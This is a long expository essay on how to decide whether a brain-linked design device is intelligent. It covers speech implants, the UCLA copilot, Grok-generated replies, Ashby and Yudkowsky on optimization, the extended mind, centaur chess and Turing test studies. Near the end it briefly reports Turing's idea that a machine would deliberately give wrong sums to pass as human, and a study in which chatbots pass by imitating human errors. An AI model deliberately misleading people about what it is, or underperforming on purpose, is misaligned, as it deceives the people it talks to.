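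Pamela McCorduck, who wrote a history of the field called *Machines Who Think*, noticed that whenever an AI program worked, the people who used it absorbed it into their own work, and AI researchers were left with the problems that nobody had solved. Since the programs that worked were no longer counted as AI, the field could never show a success.

Wang traces the effect to defining AI as getting computers to solve problems that only the human mind can solve. Under this definition, a problem stops counting as soon as a program solves it, so no machine can satisfy the definition for long. We can see this flaw before anyone builds a machine.

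But people are sometimes right to withdraw the label. Suppose the council agreed to call the device intelligent if it could design a footbridge that stood up, and the device passed by trying every arrangement of beams, the method that McCarthy and his colleagues wanted to exclude. Paul now says that the test was a bad one. He has a good case if he can say what ability they expected a pass to show, and that the device lacks it. They expected that a machine able to design this bridge could design others. But the number of arrangements grows so quickly with the number of beams that the same method might need centuries for a road bridge. Paul has found a mistake in the test, and he would say the same about a human designer who used this method.

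His case is much weaker if the device designs the road bridge, copes with the soft bank and does equally good work for the clerk, but he then says it was only calculating. Any computer that succeeds at a task does so by calculating. He could have given that reason before the trial, so his judgment never depended on the result.

Maria can protect herself by asking him to write down in advance what he would accept and why. He may still change his mind afterwards, since people do learn from trials that they asked the wrong question, but he will have to say which of his reasons was mistaken. She can also ask him to apply the same standard to people. If he now demands that the device explain why it chose an arch, she can ask whether he would call an engineer unintelligent if the engineer drew excellent arches but couldn't explain how.

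## Separate the person, the decoder and the solver

Before Paul can write down what he would accept, he has to say what he is judging. It could be the program that drew the arch, the whole device, or the device together with the engineer. The line around the parts he is judging is called the system boundary, and moving it can change the answer. For example, the whole device can read the engineer's brain activity, which the drawing program can't do alone. Of the three, perhaps only the device together with the engineer would notice a bad design.

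To draw the line, it helps to follow the engineer's request from her head to the screen:

1. Electrodes record electrical activity in her brain.
2. A decoder converts the recording into probable speech sounds, or into movements of a cursor or robot arm.
3. If she is communicating in words, a language model, which is a program that has learned which words tend to go together, converts the sounds into a probable sentence.
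4. A solver works out a design that fits the sentence.
5. A screen or a synthetic voice presents the result.

The language model in step 3 counts as part of the decoder, because its job is still to find out what she means.

### What a speech implant does

The best evidence about decoders comes from people who can no longer speak clearly. *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett, Kunz and colleagues, 2023) describes work with a woman who had ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. She tried to say sentences shown on a screen while two small grids of electrodes recorded activity in a part of her brain that controls the face and mouth. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimated how likely she was to be attempting each of the 39 phonemes, or basic sounds, of English. A language model with a 125,000-word vocabulary then picked the most probable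 sentence.

She reached 62 words a minute, more than three times the previous record for any brain-computer interface. About 24 per cent of the words were wrong.

Willett and colleagues also counted the errors before applying the language model, and about 20 per cent of the phonemes were wrong. If such errors fall at random, a four-phoneme word has about a 41 per cent chance of being fully correct (0.8⁴). Yet roughly three quarters of the words came out right, so the language model must have repaired many of them. The team concluded that good decoding doesn't rely too heavily on the language model, because the raw phonemes often made sense by themselves. That is compatible with the arithmetic, because the phonemes contained enough information to identify most of the words, but a model of English was still needed to identify them.

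Later systems make far fewer mistakes. In *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, Card, Wairagkar and colleagues (2024) gave a man with ALS four grids with a total of 256 electrodes. On the first day, after half an hour of training data, the system got 99.6 per cent of his words right with a 50-word vocabulary. With a 125,000-word vocabulary, it got 90 per cent right on the second day and 97.5 per cent after further training.

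The same man then used an improved version at home without researchers present. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports that he used it for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute, and kept a full-time job. In tests where he repeated sentences from a screen, the newest decoder was 99.2 per cent accurate.

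That system includes a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, which helps to choose between candidate sentences. By the wide definition the system is AI, since a person would have to think to work out a sentence from unreliable sounds. But it did none of the man's job for him. When he emailed a colleague, he supplied the goal and the content, and the decoder inferred the words he was trying to say. It didn't need the general intelligence that Bostrom thought a thought-reading device might require, because it picked up the sounds he was attempting to make, not concepts.

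### Remove a part and see what is lost

To find out what each part contributes, take it out or replace it with something simpler, leave everything else alone, and compare the results.

| Part | Replace it with | What a worse result shows |
|---|---|---|
| The person's brain signal | Random noise, or a recording of her at rest | She contributes something |
| The brain-computer interface | A keyboard or an eye tracker | The interface adds speed or access |
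| The decoder's language model | A weaker one, or none | It supplies some of the wording |
| The solver | A screen that only displays the request | It did work that she hadn't done |

Without his implant, the man in the two Card studies could communicate at 6.8 correct words a minute through expert interpreters, or at 6.3 by typing with a head-controlled mouse. The implant made him about eight times as fast. This made a big difference to his life, but he came up with the ideas himself with or without the implant.

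Willett and colleagues in effect ran this test on their language model. They put the same phoneme data through a better language model, and the share of wrong words fell from 24 to 17 per cent, though the woman's brain and the electrodes had not changed. They also left out one of the two electrode grids, and the error rate in that analysis rose from 21 to 32 per cent. Accuracy therefore depended on both the brain signal and the language model.

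A short word list also reduces word errors. When the woman used a 50-word vocabulary, the neural network got slightly more phonemes wrong than before, but only 9 per cent of words were wrong. The team then reprocessed the recordings with longer and longer word lists, and most of the advantage disappeared well before the list reached 1,000 words. Comparing the accuracy of two implants therefore requires knowing how many words each could choose from.

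If removing a part makes the result worse, that shows only that the part was necessary. It may not have contributed the most, since removing another part might have made the result just as bad.

### A copilot that guesses the goal

This limit matters for a device that Johannes Lee, Jonathan Kao and colleagues built at the University of California, Los Angeles. According to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), four people tested it, three without motor impairments and one paralysed from the waist down. They wore a cap that recorded brain activity through the scalp, which needs no surgery but gives a less reliable signal than an implant. A decoder turned the signal into movements of a cursor or a robot arm. A second program, the "copilot", observed these movements and had a camera. It inferred the user's target and helped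 them reach it.

The participants did two tasks with the copilot on and off. In one, they moved the cursor to eight targets and held it on each for at least half a second. In the other, they used the robot arm to move four blocks to set positions on a table. Everyone was significantly faster with the copilot. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a review of the field, reports that with the copilot on, the unimpaired participants hit cursor targets at 2.1 times their rate without it, and the paralysed man at 3.9 times. He couldn't complete the block task with the copilot off, but with it on he finished in about six and a half minutes, and his success rate was 93 per cent.

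Here the experimenters set the goal and the participant tried to signal it. The decoder estimated a direction of movement, and the copilot guessed the target and did some of the steering. Unlike the language model in a speech implant, the copilot solved part of the user's problem, namely how to get a gripper to a block. Most people solve that problem without noticing, and it is much simpler than designing a bridge, but the participant couldn't solve it with the decoder alone.

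To measure how much the man contributed, someone would have to leave the copilot on, rather than switch it off, and feed it noise in place of his brain signal. If the blocks still reached their positions, he was adding nothing. Another useful test would be to give him an odd goal, such as leaving a block halfway between two of the set positions, and see whether he could achieve it with the copilot on.

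Eduardo Fernández, a bioengineer commenting on the study in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), explained why a copilot can help so much. Once a person has decided to pick up a glass of water, the movements are much the same every time, so the hard part for a machine is identifying what the person wants. He thought the copilot helped without taking control away from the user. That is plausible when there are eight targets and the user can steer towards any of them, but an unusual goal would test this better. He also warned that the study included only one patient and that neither task was meant to resemble daily life.

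Other systems leave even more to the machine. In *Shared Control of Bimanual Robotic Limbs With a Brain-Machine Interface for Self-Feeding*, the user makes a few choices, such as which food to eat and how big a piece to cut, and two robot arms do the rest. *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs) for daily activities*, a 2026 editorial, describes a system by Douglas and colleagues in which the user can control a robot's movements directly or just specify a goal and leave the planning to the machine. A user who only specifies a goal is in the same position as the engineer.

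### Words that nobody thought

The removal test can mislead us about who stated the problem. Suppose we take out the solver and the screen still shows a clear, complete request for "a footbridge, forty metres, no pier, steel if possible". We would conclude that the engineer had worked all this out herself, but she may never have thought "steel if possible". When the brain signal is weak, a language model trained on ordinary English may fill the gap with a likely phrase.

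The man in the home study saw this happen when he marked each sentence for accuracy. He rated "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" only "mostly correct", and he marked as incorrect a sentence containing "i want to get access to the premium waters for the anna doll". Both look suspicious, but he also found one wrong word in "thank you and i will have this later". No reader could tell which word it was, so fluent output is no evidence that the person thought it.

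Researchers ask people to repeat sentences from a screen because the simplest way to catch invented words is to know the right answer beforehand. In free conversation they have to ask the speaker. Card and colleagues (2024) confirmed what the man had meant in 925 of 1,189 sentences by asking him, looking at the context, and checking the sentence against the decoder's phoneme probabilities. Context is the weakest of these checks, because a good language model also produces words that fit the context. In one session they went through all 43 sentences with him and found that 2.5 per cent of the words were wrong.

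At home he had to judge the accuracy himself. He rated 53 per cent of his sentences as completely right at once, corrected another 13 per cent, and called 26 per cent mostly correct. Card and colleagues had no independent way to check these ratings. The ratings are well below what the 99 per cent from the repetition tests might suggest, partly because he often ran several sentences together, and a single wrong word meant that the whole run was not completely right.

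Invented content is a bigger worry with inner speech, the words people say silently to themselves, because nobody else can observe it. *Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses* (2023) said that imagined speech probably bypasses most of the brain areas that control the speech muscles. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) found inner speech in those areas in all four of their participants, as a weaker version of the pattern for attempted speech. Three of them imagined whole sentences while a decoder worked in real time. With a 50-word vocabulary, the decoder's word error rate ranged from 14 to 33 per cent. Two of the three also tried a 125,000-word vocabulary, and the error rate ranged from 26 to 54 per cent.

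The team also tested whether a decoder could pick up inner speech that nobody had asked for. They asked two participants to count certain coloured shapes in a grid, such as those of one kind and colour. People often count silently in words, so number words should appear in the decoder's output. But any ordinary language model has learned that "three" tends to follow "two", so it could turn one correctly decoded number into a convincing count.

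Kunz and colleagues therefore replaced the full language model with one that contained only number words and chose each word without regard to its neighbours. The decoded numbers still rose during a trial for both participants. Because this model would produce numbers from any recording, they also ran it on recordings of people imagining ordinary sentences, and there the numbers didn't rise. Finally, they put the full language model back, and for one participant it produced an average of 2.0 number words in the counting trials and 0.09 in the sentence trials. The counting must have come from the participants, since the number-only model had no information about the order of numbers.

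The decoder did much worse when participants thought freely about a topic, such as a favourite quotation from a film. It produced more words than when they tried to clear their minds, so it was responding to something, but the sentences were mostly gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase. Kunz and colleagues decided not to publish the phrases because they couldn't tell whether these represented what anyone had been thinking. That was the right decision, since readers would have remembered the plausible ones.

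Another check is to ask the person to stop cooperating. The essay *Superintelligence, Superintimate* describes work by Tang and colleagues, who used brain scans and a language model to reconstruct the gist of what people were hearing or imagining. The method failed when people didn't cooperate, and they could disrupt it by thinking about something else. If the text had come entirely from the language model, their cooperation would have made no difference.

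So the technology cannot yet serve an engineer who "only thinks about the problem." With a present-day implant, she would have to deliberately say her request to herself in words, and she should read the result.

### Implants with a chatbot behind them

The speech trials that began to report results in 2026 follow the same pattern as the earlier ones. In June, surgeons in Michigan gave a 68-year-old woman the first implant in a trial by Paradromics, which plans to include ten people. Entrepreneur's *She Couldn’t Speak Until a Revolutionary Brain Implant* reports that she has since talked to her grandchildren on the phone. News India Times' *She lost her voice* reports that Matthew Willsey, who led the operation, compared the process to dictating a message to a phone. His comparison describes the line between person and decoder well, because a dictation program transcribes a message that the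 speaker composes.

Kenneth Shock, who has ALS, is the second participant in Neuralink's speech trial, VOICE, and received his implant in January 2026. According to Ta Nea's *Η ώρα της τηλεπάθειας ήρθε! Η Neuralink μετέτρεψε σκέψεις ασθενούς σε ομιλία* (2026), the engineers trained his decoder on sentences that he first spoke aloud, then mouthed, and then only imagined. In a later video he imagined saying "I love you" and the system said it in a copy of his old voice. *Neuralink впервые показала, как мысленная речь превращается в слова* (2026) points out that the implant doesn't pick up stray thoughts or memories, because the user has to make a deliberate mental effort to speak or move.

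Other users have added a chatbot to the chain. Brad Smith, who has ALS and a Neuralink implant, controls a cursor with his brain. In Fox News' *Brain implant enables ALS patient to communicate using AI*, he describes a chat app that listens to the conversation around him and suggests replies. Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, writes the replies, and a synthetic copy of Smith's voice speaks the one he picks. When a friend wanted a present for a girlfriend who loves horses, Smith picked the suggestion of a bouquet of carrots. He openly credited the chatbot with the idea, which led Futurism's *Nonverbal Elon Stan* to ask who the author of such remarks is.

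The removal test shows fairly clearly that Grok solved the problem and the implant only moved the cursor. Smith could have picked the same carrots with an eye tracker, but without Grok he would have had to think of a present himself. The friend supplied the problem, and Smith judged the solution. His choice mattered because he could have rejected every option, but someone who heard the joke in his voice would give him credit for more than choosing.

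Florian Solzbacher, the president of the implant maker Blackrock, calls this kind of output "shared agency", meaning a person and a machine each pick part of it. In Regalado, *Brain implants could be the next computer mouse*, he asks who is making the decisions when such a system adapts to its user. We can often find out for a single remark if the app records the options it offered and anything Smith typed himself.

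The closest thing so far to the footbridge device appeared in November 2026. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) reports that a participant in the VOICE trial can give commands to a Grok agent, which carries out tasks on his computer. RBC-Ukraine's *Управління iPhone силою думки* says he silently says "Hey Neuralink" and then the command. One person has tried this prototype, and Neuralink has published no figures for its speed or accuracy.

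The participant supplies the goal, the decoder guesses his words, and Grok does the task. Without Grok, the system would only display a sentence on a screen. Testing whether this system is intelligent therefore means testing Grok, which can be done with typed commands.

Putting a solver behind a decoder creates a new risk, because the solver acts on whatever sentence it receives. Suppose the engineer's request is two hundred words long and her decoder gets 99.2 per cent of words right, as the best one did in repetition tests. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole request is correct is 0.992 to the power of 200, or about 20 per cent. Most of the mistakes would be harmless, but one could turn "forty metres" into "fourteen metres", and even a capable solver would then base its design on the wrong measurement.

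The engineer should therefore see and confirm the decoded request before the solver starts. The device should keep a copy so that Maria and Paul can compare the confirmed request with the finished design. If the drawings show an arch that the request doesn't mention, the arch came from the solver.

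## Work out how much of the solving the machine does

Even if the arch came from the solver, Paul can still argue that the engineer did the part that mattered, because she asked for the right bridge. To answer him, Maria needs a way to compare the engineer's contribution with the machine's. W. Ross Ashby, from whom Engelbart took the phrase "intelligence amplifier", offered one in the 1950s.

### Solving as selecting

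In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) treats solving a problem as selecting the right answer from the possibilities. He sets aside the question of what intelligence really is and asks where answers can be found. They are everywhere, he argues, because any random process will produce all of them if it runs for long enough, along with a vast amount of rubbish. A child who doodles with mathematical symbols may write down a true equation, but she will write false ones just as readily. As she learns mathematics, she produces fewer equations because she has learned which ones to leave out.

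He expected critics to say that a machine can select only what its designer built it to select, and so can do no more than the designer. He replied that medieval engineers could have argued in the same way that no machine can give out more work than a man puts in. Yet one man shovelling coal into a furnace can keep every wheel in a factory turning, because the burning coal supplies most of the power. Selection can also happen in two stages. A gardener selects only the sieve, which then removes all the stones from the soil.

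Ashby measured selection in bits. A choice between two possibilities is one bit, and each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities. He imagined needing a plumber and knowing only two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green would be a one-bit selection. His secretary would then also select Green, but by finding his number among 50,000 others in the directory, which is a selection of 15.6 bits.

Ashby hoped to use the same method on whole societies. People would state what they wanted, such as fewer than 100,000 unemployed and fewer than ten violent crimes a week, and a machine would search for a form of organisation that met those conditions. His homeostat, a small machine with four needles, already worked on this principle. It had about 300,000 possible settings, taken from a table of random numbers, and it kept changing them until the needles settled at the centre. Ashby supplied the settings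 without knowing which would work.

The engineer's conditions (no pier, a crowd on the deck, little money) serve the same purpose as Ashby's conditions for society, so Ashby would have called her device an amplifier. That doesn't support Paul, because by Ashby's account a good enough intelligence amplifier is an AI. He thought such a machine would have more intelligence than its designer, and that the extra intelligence would be in the machine.

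### Counting the selection in bits

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, gave a general way to count. Rank all the possible outcomes from best to worst, and count those at least as good as the one achieved. Then:

optimization power in bits = log₂ (all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

An outcome that only one in a million would equal scores about 20 bits, and one in a trillion scores about 40.

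Suppose a person thinks "shortest round trip through these 20 cities", and a computer returns the answer. Starting from any one city, she could visit the other 19 in 19! orders. That counts each round trip twice, once in each direction, so there are 19!/2 possible tours, or about 6 × 10¹⁶. Picking the shortest takes about 56 bits of selection. The computer does all of that selection, because the person's request doesn't rule out any tours. If the computer had settled for any of the thousand best tours, it would have done only about 46 bits.

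The same arithmetic can show that a person did part of the work. Suppose she also specifies that ten of the cities be visited consecutively in a fixed order. Only 10! tours remain, or about 3.6 million, and choosing among them takes 22 bits. If her order is part of the shortest tour, she has made 34 bits of the selection herself. The numbered argument lacked a way to measure how much of a problem the person leaves to the computer, and this calculation provides one. For example, an engineer who asks only for the thickness of a truss leaves the computer very little to solve.

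To work out who solved the problem, we should count only the possibilities that the request left open. If the traveller chose her 20 cities from a list of 100, she could have done so in about 5 × 10²⁰ ways, which makes her choice a selection of 69 bits, more than the computer's 56. We shouldn't count those 69 bits as solving, because she was choosing the problem that the computer then solved.

Yudkowsky admitted that nobody can calculate the number for most real problems. For example, nobody knows how many footbridges are possible. Maria and Paul can still go through the finished design and check which features the request had already settled.

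### What the count leaves out

A laptop can find the shortest tour of 20 cities, a selection of 56 bits, in seconds. Trying every tour at a million a second would take about 1,900 years, but a standard method from 1962 builds up the answer from smaller groups of cities. For each group, it keeps only the shortest route through it to each possible last city. This takes fewer than 200 million steps for 20 cities, and the program fits on a page. The program does all of the solving and can do nothing else, so a machine's large share of the work is no evidence of general intelligence.

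Ashby knew that a huge search can sometimes be made easy. He described a problem with a thousand components, each of which could take a hundred values. Testing every combination would take a time "almost beyond thinking". But if the solver can settle each component separately, it needs only 100,000 tests, which take a little over a day at one a second. The number of bits is the same in both cases, because it measures how small a share of the combinations would solve the problem, not how much work it takes to find one.

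A commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* made this objection with two tasks. The first is to write ten million binary digits in which no two neighbours differ. Only two strings qualify, all ones and all zeros, so success scores nearly ten million bits, although a beginner could write the program. The second is to write ten million digits that play as a pleasant song. This is much harder, but success scores fewer bits because far more strings qualify. Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy only because we spot the pattern at once. A solver that could only try random strings and learn whether each one passed would find the song easier.

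His reply is correct, but it means that bits alone don't measure what most people mean by intelligence, and he didn't claim they do. He defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which requires success on many kinds of problem. His next post, *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* (2008), added that we should divide optimization power by the resources a system uses, or by the optimization that went into making it. Another commenter pointed out that a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous bank account can achieve more than Einstein, but nobody would call him more intelligent.

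Some of the credit for what a system solves may belong to its programmers. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by examining 200 million possible moves a second. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, called the victory a human achievement by the IBM team and said that the machine was "only intelligent the way your programmable alarm clock is intelligent". He was right that it was narrow, and *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* uses it as a prime example of a program that can't apply its ability to anything else. But Deep Blue chose the moves, and IBM's programmers, who deserve the credit for building it, could not have found the winning ones themselves. As Yudkowsky observed, they did their work once, whereas the machine had to search afresh in every game.

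Suppose the traveller gives her request to one of the AI models of late 2026. The model can recognise a familiar type of problem, write the page of code and run it. The code makes the whole 56-bit selection, but the model has chosen the method, as Ashby's gardener chose the sieve. If the traveller had opened a route-planning program instead, she would have chosen the method herself. So Maria and Paul should find out whether the person or the machine chose the method, as well as which of them narrowed down the options. They should then give the same device a different kind of problem, such as a school timetable, and see whether it again chooses a suitable method. Success on the second problem would be evidence of generality, which the size of the first selection doesn't show.

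### Whether the pair does the thinking

Paul may object to dividing up the work at all. In his view, the engineer and her device think together, so asking for the device's share makes no more sense than asking for the share of the left half of her brain.

The best-known defence of this view is *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998). Its first example is the computer game Tetris, in which a player has to judge whether a falling shape will fit into a gap. She can turn the shape 90 degrees in her head, which takes about a second, or press a button to turn it on the screen, which takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button. Clark and Chalmers then imagined a future player with a brain implant that turns the shape as fast as the button does. We would probably say that the implant's work was part of her thinking. But the button does the same job, and the only obvious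 difference is that the implant is inside her skull.

They drew from such cases what philosophers call the parity principle. Under this principle, when something outside the head does a job that we would call thinking if it happened inside the head, it is part of the thinking.

Clark and Chalmers applied the same reasoning to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in the notebook he always carries and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did before she remembered. The notebook entry counts as a belief because Otto nearly always consults the notebook before acting when it is relevant, can do so easily, and trusts its contents without question. He had also accepted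 the information when he wrote it down, though they were less sure that this was necessary.

This argument doesn't help people who hope to merge with machines show that they have avoided building an AI, though they may like it because it would make the solver's abilities their own. If the engineer had designed the arch in her head, we would call that thinking, so by the parity principle the device's designing is thinking too. Under the principle, the device's work counts as hers only because it counts as thought.

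The principle also applies to other people. Clark and Chalmers saw no reason why one person's mind could not extend into another's, and suggested that a waiter might store some of a regular customer's beliefs about his favourite meals. If the engineer's device secretly sent her requests to a designer in another town, and she relied on him closely enough, he could count as part of her mind, but the council would still want the drawings to name him.

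The conditions that Otto meets fit the engineer badly, because she checks a design before accepting it. She would come closer to meeting them if she stopped checking. This doesn't refute the conditions, since Clark and Chalmers proposed them for beliefs, not designs. But they make a poor test for a council that wants to know whether anyone competent has looked at the bridge, because the less the engineer checks the device's work, the more easily the device qualifies as part of her mind.

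Adams and Aizawa made the main objection in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*. They opened with a joke that a pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to the mathematician. Their point is that a thing can be connected to a thinker without being part of the thinker, just as the nerves that control a muscle are connected to it but aren't part of it. To decide whether a process is thinking, we need to know what kind of process it is, and they admitted that psychology has no established account of what makes a process cognitive.

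They proposed that thinking involves states with a meaning of their own, unlike a stop sign, which means "stop" only because people have agreed that it does. They didn't rule out minds that extend into tools, but held that the evidence suggests none exist. Part of that evidence was that brains could handle language and recognise faces in varied conditions, while phones and personal computers could not. Phones can now do both, though perhaps very differently from a brain, so this part of the evidence no longer holds.

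The objection still holds against merging as well as against Paul. If a connection doesn't make the device part of the engineer's mind, neither does an implant that improves the connection. Whether or not the device thinks, she can't claim its design as her own thought just because a wire joins them.

In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams and Maher defend the extended mind. They deny that the main argument for it makes this mistake, but agree that we need to know when thinking spreads across a connected system. They argue that this happens only when the system as a whole takes responsibility for what it means. The council could therefore ask whether the engineer can defend the arch, find its faults and change it. If she can, her work and the device's belong together in a way that a client's and an architect's usually don't, but this isn't true if she only passes on the drawings.

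Krakauer (2026) offers a version of the pair view for machines and their tools, arguing in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that intelligence belongs to the "expanded individual-tool system". He compares testing an AI model without its tools to testing a literate person who is not allowed to write anything down. People owe much of their cognitive power to writing, mathematics and institutions, which developed after the brain had largely stopped evolving.

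This is good advice for anyone testing a product, since a model with a calculator and a web browser can do things that the model alone can't. Krakauer's statistics do less to support the larger claim. He compared scores on five tests for two groups of seven models. A single general factor explained 92 per cent of the variation in the group released up to March 2024, but 77 per cent in the group from the following six months. He attributes the fall to specialisation, including the use of tools, but a change in how test scores vary together doesn't show what intelligence belongs to. His expanded system also needs no person, so in the footbridge example it would include the solver and its software but not the engineer.

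### What happened to the chess teams

We can test whether a person and a machine together do better than the machine alone, whatever we call the pair. Chess players have been running this test for two decades.

After his defeat, Kasparov became interested in people and computers playing as partners. Laboratorium's *Passages to Ponder, Chess Edition* (2010) reproduces his account of a 2005 tournament open to any combination of the two. The chess supercomputer Hydra was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. Two American amateurs with three computers won, finishing ahead of grandmasters and of opponents with more computing power. Kasparov credited their skill at "coaching" the computers to look very deeply into positions.

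Such a contribution can be tiny when measured in bits. Choosing between three different moves recommended by three programs takes only 1.6 bits of selection, while the programs have searched an enormous number of positions. Yet how the amateurs used their machines decided the tournament. This is good evidence for Paul's view, since the team was better than its computers would have been alone. It also shows that a small share of the selecting can be the most valuable.

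The advantage didn't last. According to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), the human partner had mainly decided which program to follow when they recommended different moves, and chess programs then became so strong that this no longer helped. Choosing between programs became useful again when later ones worked on different principles, but by then another program could make the choice. Researchers combined up to ten systems, each trained for a different strategy, so that when one got stuck the program switched to another. The combination played better than AlphaZero, the chess program they had started from, and did better on puzzles that ordinary chess programs can't handle.

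Some players think people still have something to add. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess*, an interview with a leading American player, describes research into openings as a collaboration between person and program. But experts may be taking credit for the program's moves. Testing whether they help would require giving an expert and a novice the same program and computing time, telling the novice to play whatever it recommends, and comparing their results over many games.

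*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) points out that people in a team learn each other's strengths by talking, which a player can't do with a neural network that can't explain its moves. The player may therefore overrule the network in positions where it is right.

Grace's reading group argued about the same question in 2014. In the discussion under *SRG 4*, one participant said that a team of people and AI could become superintelligent without limit, and another replied that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI. The first agreed, but said the team would still be better than the AI alone, because people would cover the areas where it was weak. Teams had this advantage in chess in 2005, but it lasts only as long as the machine has weaknesses that its partner can recognise. If we found that the engineer improves her device's bridges, we would therefore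 have to check again with each new version of the device.

### Proofs from a single prompt

In mathematics, people have recently contributed much less to some solutions than the chess amateurs did. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. When a proof came from one prompt, a person had stated the problem and the model did almost all the remaining selecting.

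This is very similar to the footbridge scene, except that the machine received the problem as text. It is also a poor example of an extended mind, because a person who sends one message and waits for the reply is no more closely connected to the solver than a client is to an architect.

But the machine may have had much less selecting left to do than the problem alone suggests. Later that month OpenAI released a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof. Douglas, Gross and colleagues also said in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that the proof did not properly credit the earlier human work it rests on.

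Ashby wrote that few problems are wholly new, and that knowing related ones helps the solver avoid regions where a solution is unlikely, so it starts partway to the goal. If earlier mathematicians had already found the right approach, the model had far fewer possibilities left to search. Anyone who judges the model's ability by the proof should therefore start from what was already in the literature.

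The complaint about credit doesn't show that somebody else solved the problem. If a human mathematician proves a theorem without citing earlier work she used, her colleagues will tell her to correct the paper, but they will still say she proved it. Maria can ask Paul to apply the same rule to the footbridge. If the solver learned from thousands of bridges people had drawn, those people deserve some of the credit for its skill, but none of them designed the footbridge.

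People also chose which problems to give the model, and in mathematics a good question can be worth more than many answers. The engineer likewise decided that the town needed a bridge with no pier in midstream, and she can take credit for that decision even if the machine did all the designing.

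## Decide whether intelligent behaviour is enough

People who see the footbridge device work may say it "responds intelligently" to the engineer's thoughts. They would be assuming that good responses are enough to make it intelligent. Paul could accept that the device did all the designing, and that the design was excellent, and still deny that it is intelligent. He might object to how it produces its designs, or think it doesn't understand what a bridge is.

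He and Maria therefore have to decide whether to judge the device by its behaviour, its inner mechanism or its understanding. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued about this since 1950, mostly by imagining machines that hold conversations.

### Turing's game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. He wrote that if the answer depended on how people ordinarily use the words "machine" and "think", we would have to find it by an opinion poll, which he thought absurd.

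A man and a woman sit out of sight and exchange typed messages with an interrogator, who tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Then a machine takes the man's place, and we see whether the interrogator guesses wrong as often as before. In the version most people now call the Turing test, the interrogator only has to tell a machine from a human.

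Typing hides the machine's body and voice, which Turing thought irrelevant, and lets the interrogator ask about almost anything. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the witness spends about 30 seconds adding 34,957 to 70,764 and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing doesn't mention the error there, but later says a machine playing the game would get some sums wrong on purpose, because perfect arithmetic would give it away.

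Turing saw that the test could be unfair to machines. A man pretending to be a computer would fail at once because he is slow and inaccurate, and a machine might likewise fail because it does something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. Turing called this objection "a very strong one", but replied that it needn't trouble us if a machine passes anyway. Passing therefore counts in a machine's favour, even though failing proves little. The footbridge device would fail because it can't chat, and the council would learn nothing about its bridges from that result.

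Others objected that a machine might pass without feeling anything. Turing answered that if we demand proof of feeling, none of us can be sure that anyone else thinks. Instead, we follow the "polite convention that everyone thinks". He agreed that consciousness is mysterious, but didn't think we had to solve the mystery before answering his question.

In 1950, Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of the imitation game. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) argues that he meant the game as a thought experiment, and that McCarthy and Minsky took it as a definition of the goal and never thought of running it. Turing did say he was asking about imaginable computers, not those that existed then. But he also wrote that the only really satisfactory support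 for his prediction would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment.

### What happened when people ran the test

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the experiment with modern chatbots. Each interrogator used a split screen to chat with a person and a machine at the same time, and had five minutes, or fifteen in a separate replication, to decide which was the person. Nearly 500 people took part, some students at the University of California San Diego and the rest recruited online.

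According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over a real person as the human 73 per cent of the time. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56 per cent of the time, which is statistically no different from a coin toss. Both models had a prompt to play a particular character with a particular writing style. Without it, the rates fell to 36 per cent for GPT-4.5 and 38 per cent for LLaMa.

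The prompt doubled GPT-4.5's score without teaching the models any mathematics or engineering. The people who wrote it had worked out what would make the models appear human, which Benjamin Bergen said the models seemed less able to do for themselves. He also said that the models won by making the kinds of mistakes people make, and that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

The older systems in the study are even better evidence that the test doesn't measure problem-solving. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, looks for key words and returns stock phrases, so a remark about your father gets a question about him. Interrogators took it for the human 23 per cent of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o at 21 per cent, even though GPT-4o can write software and ELIZA can only chat. To meet Turing's forecast, a machine had to fool 30 per cent of interrogators. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa did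 that even without a character to play, about a quarter of a century late, and ELIZA was only seven points short.

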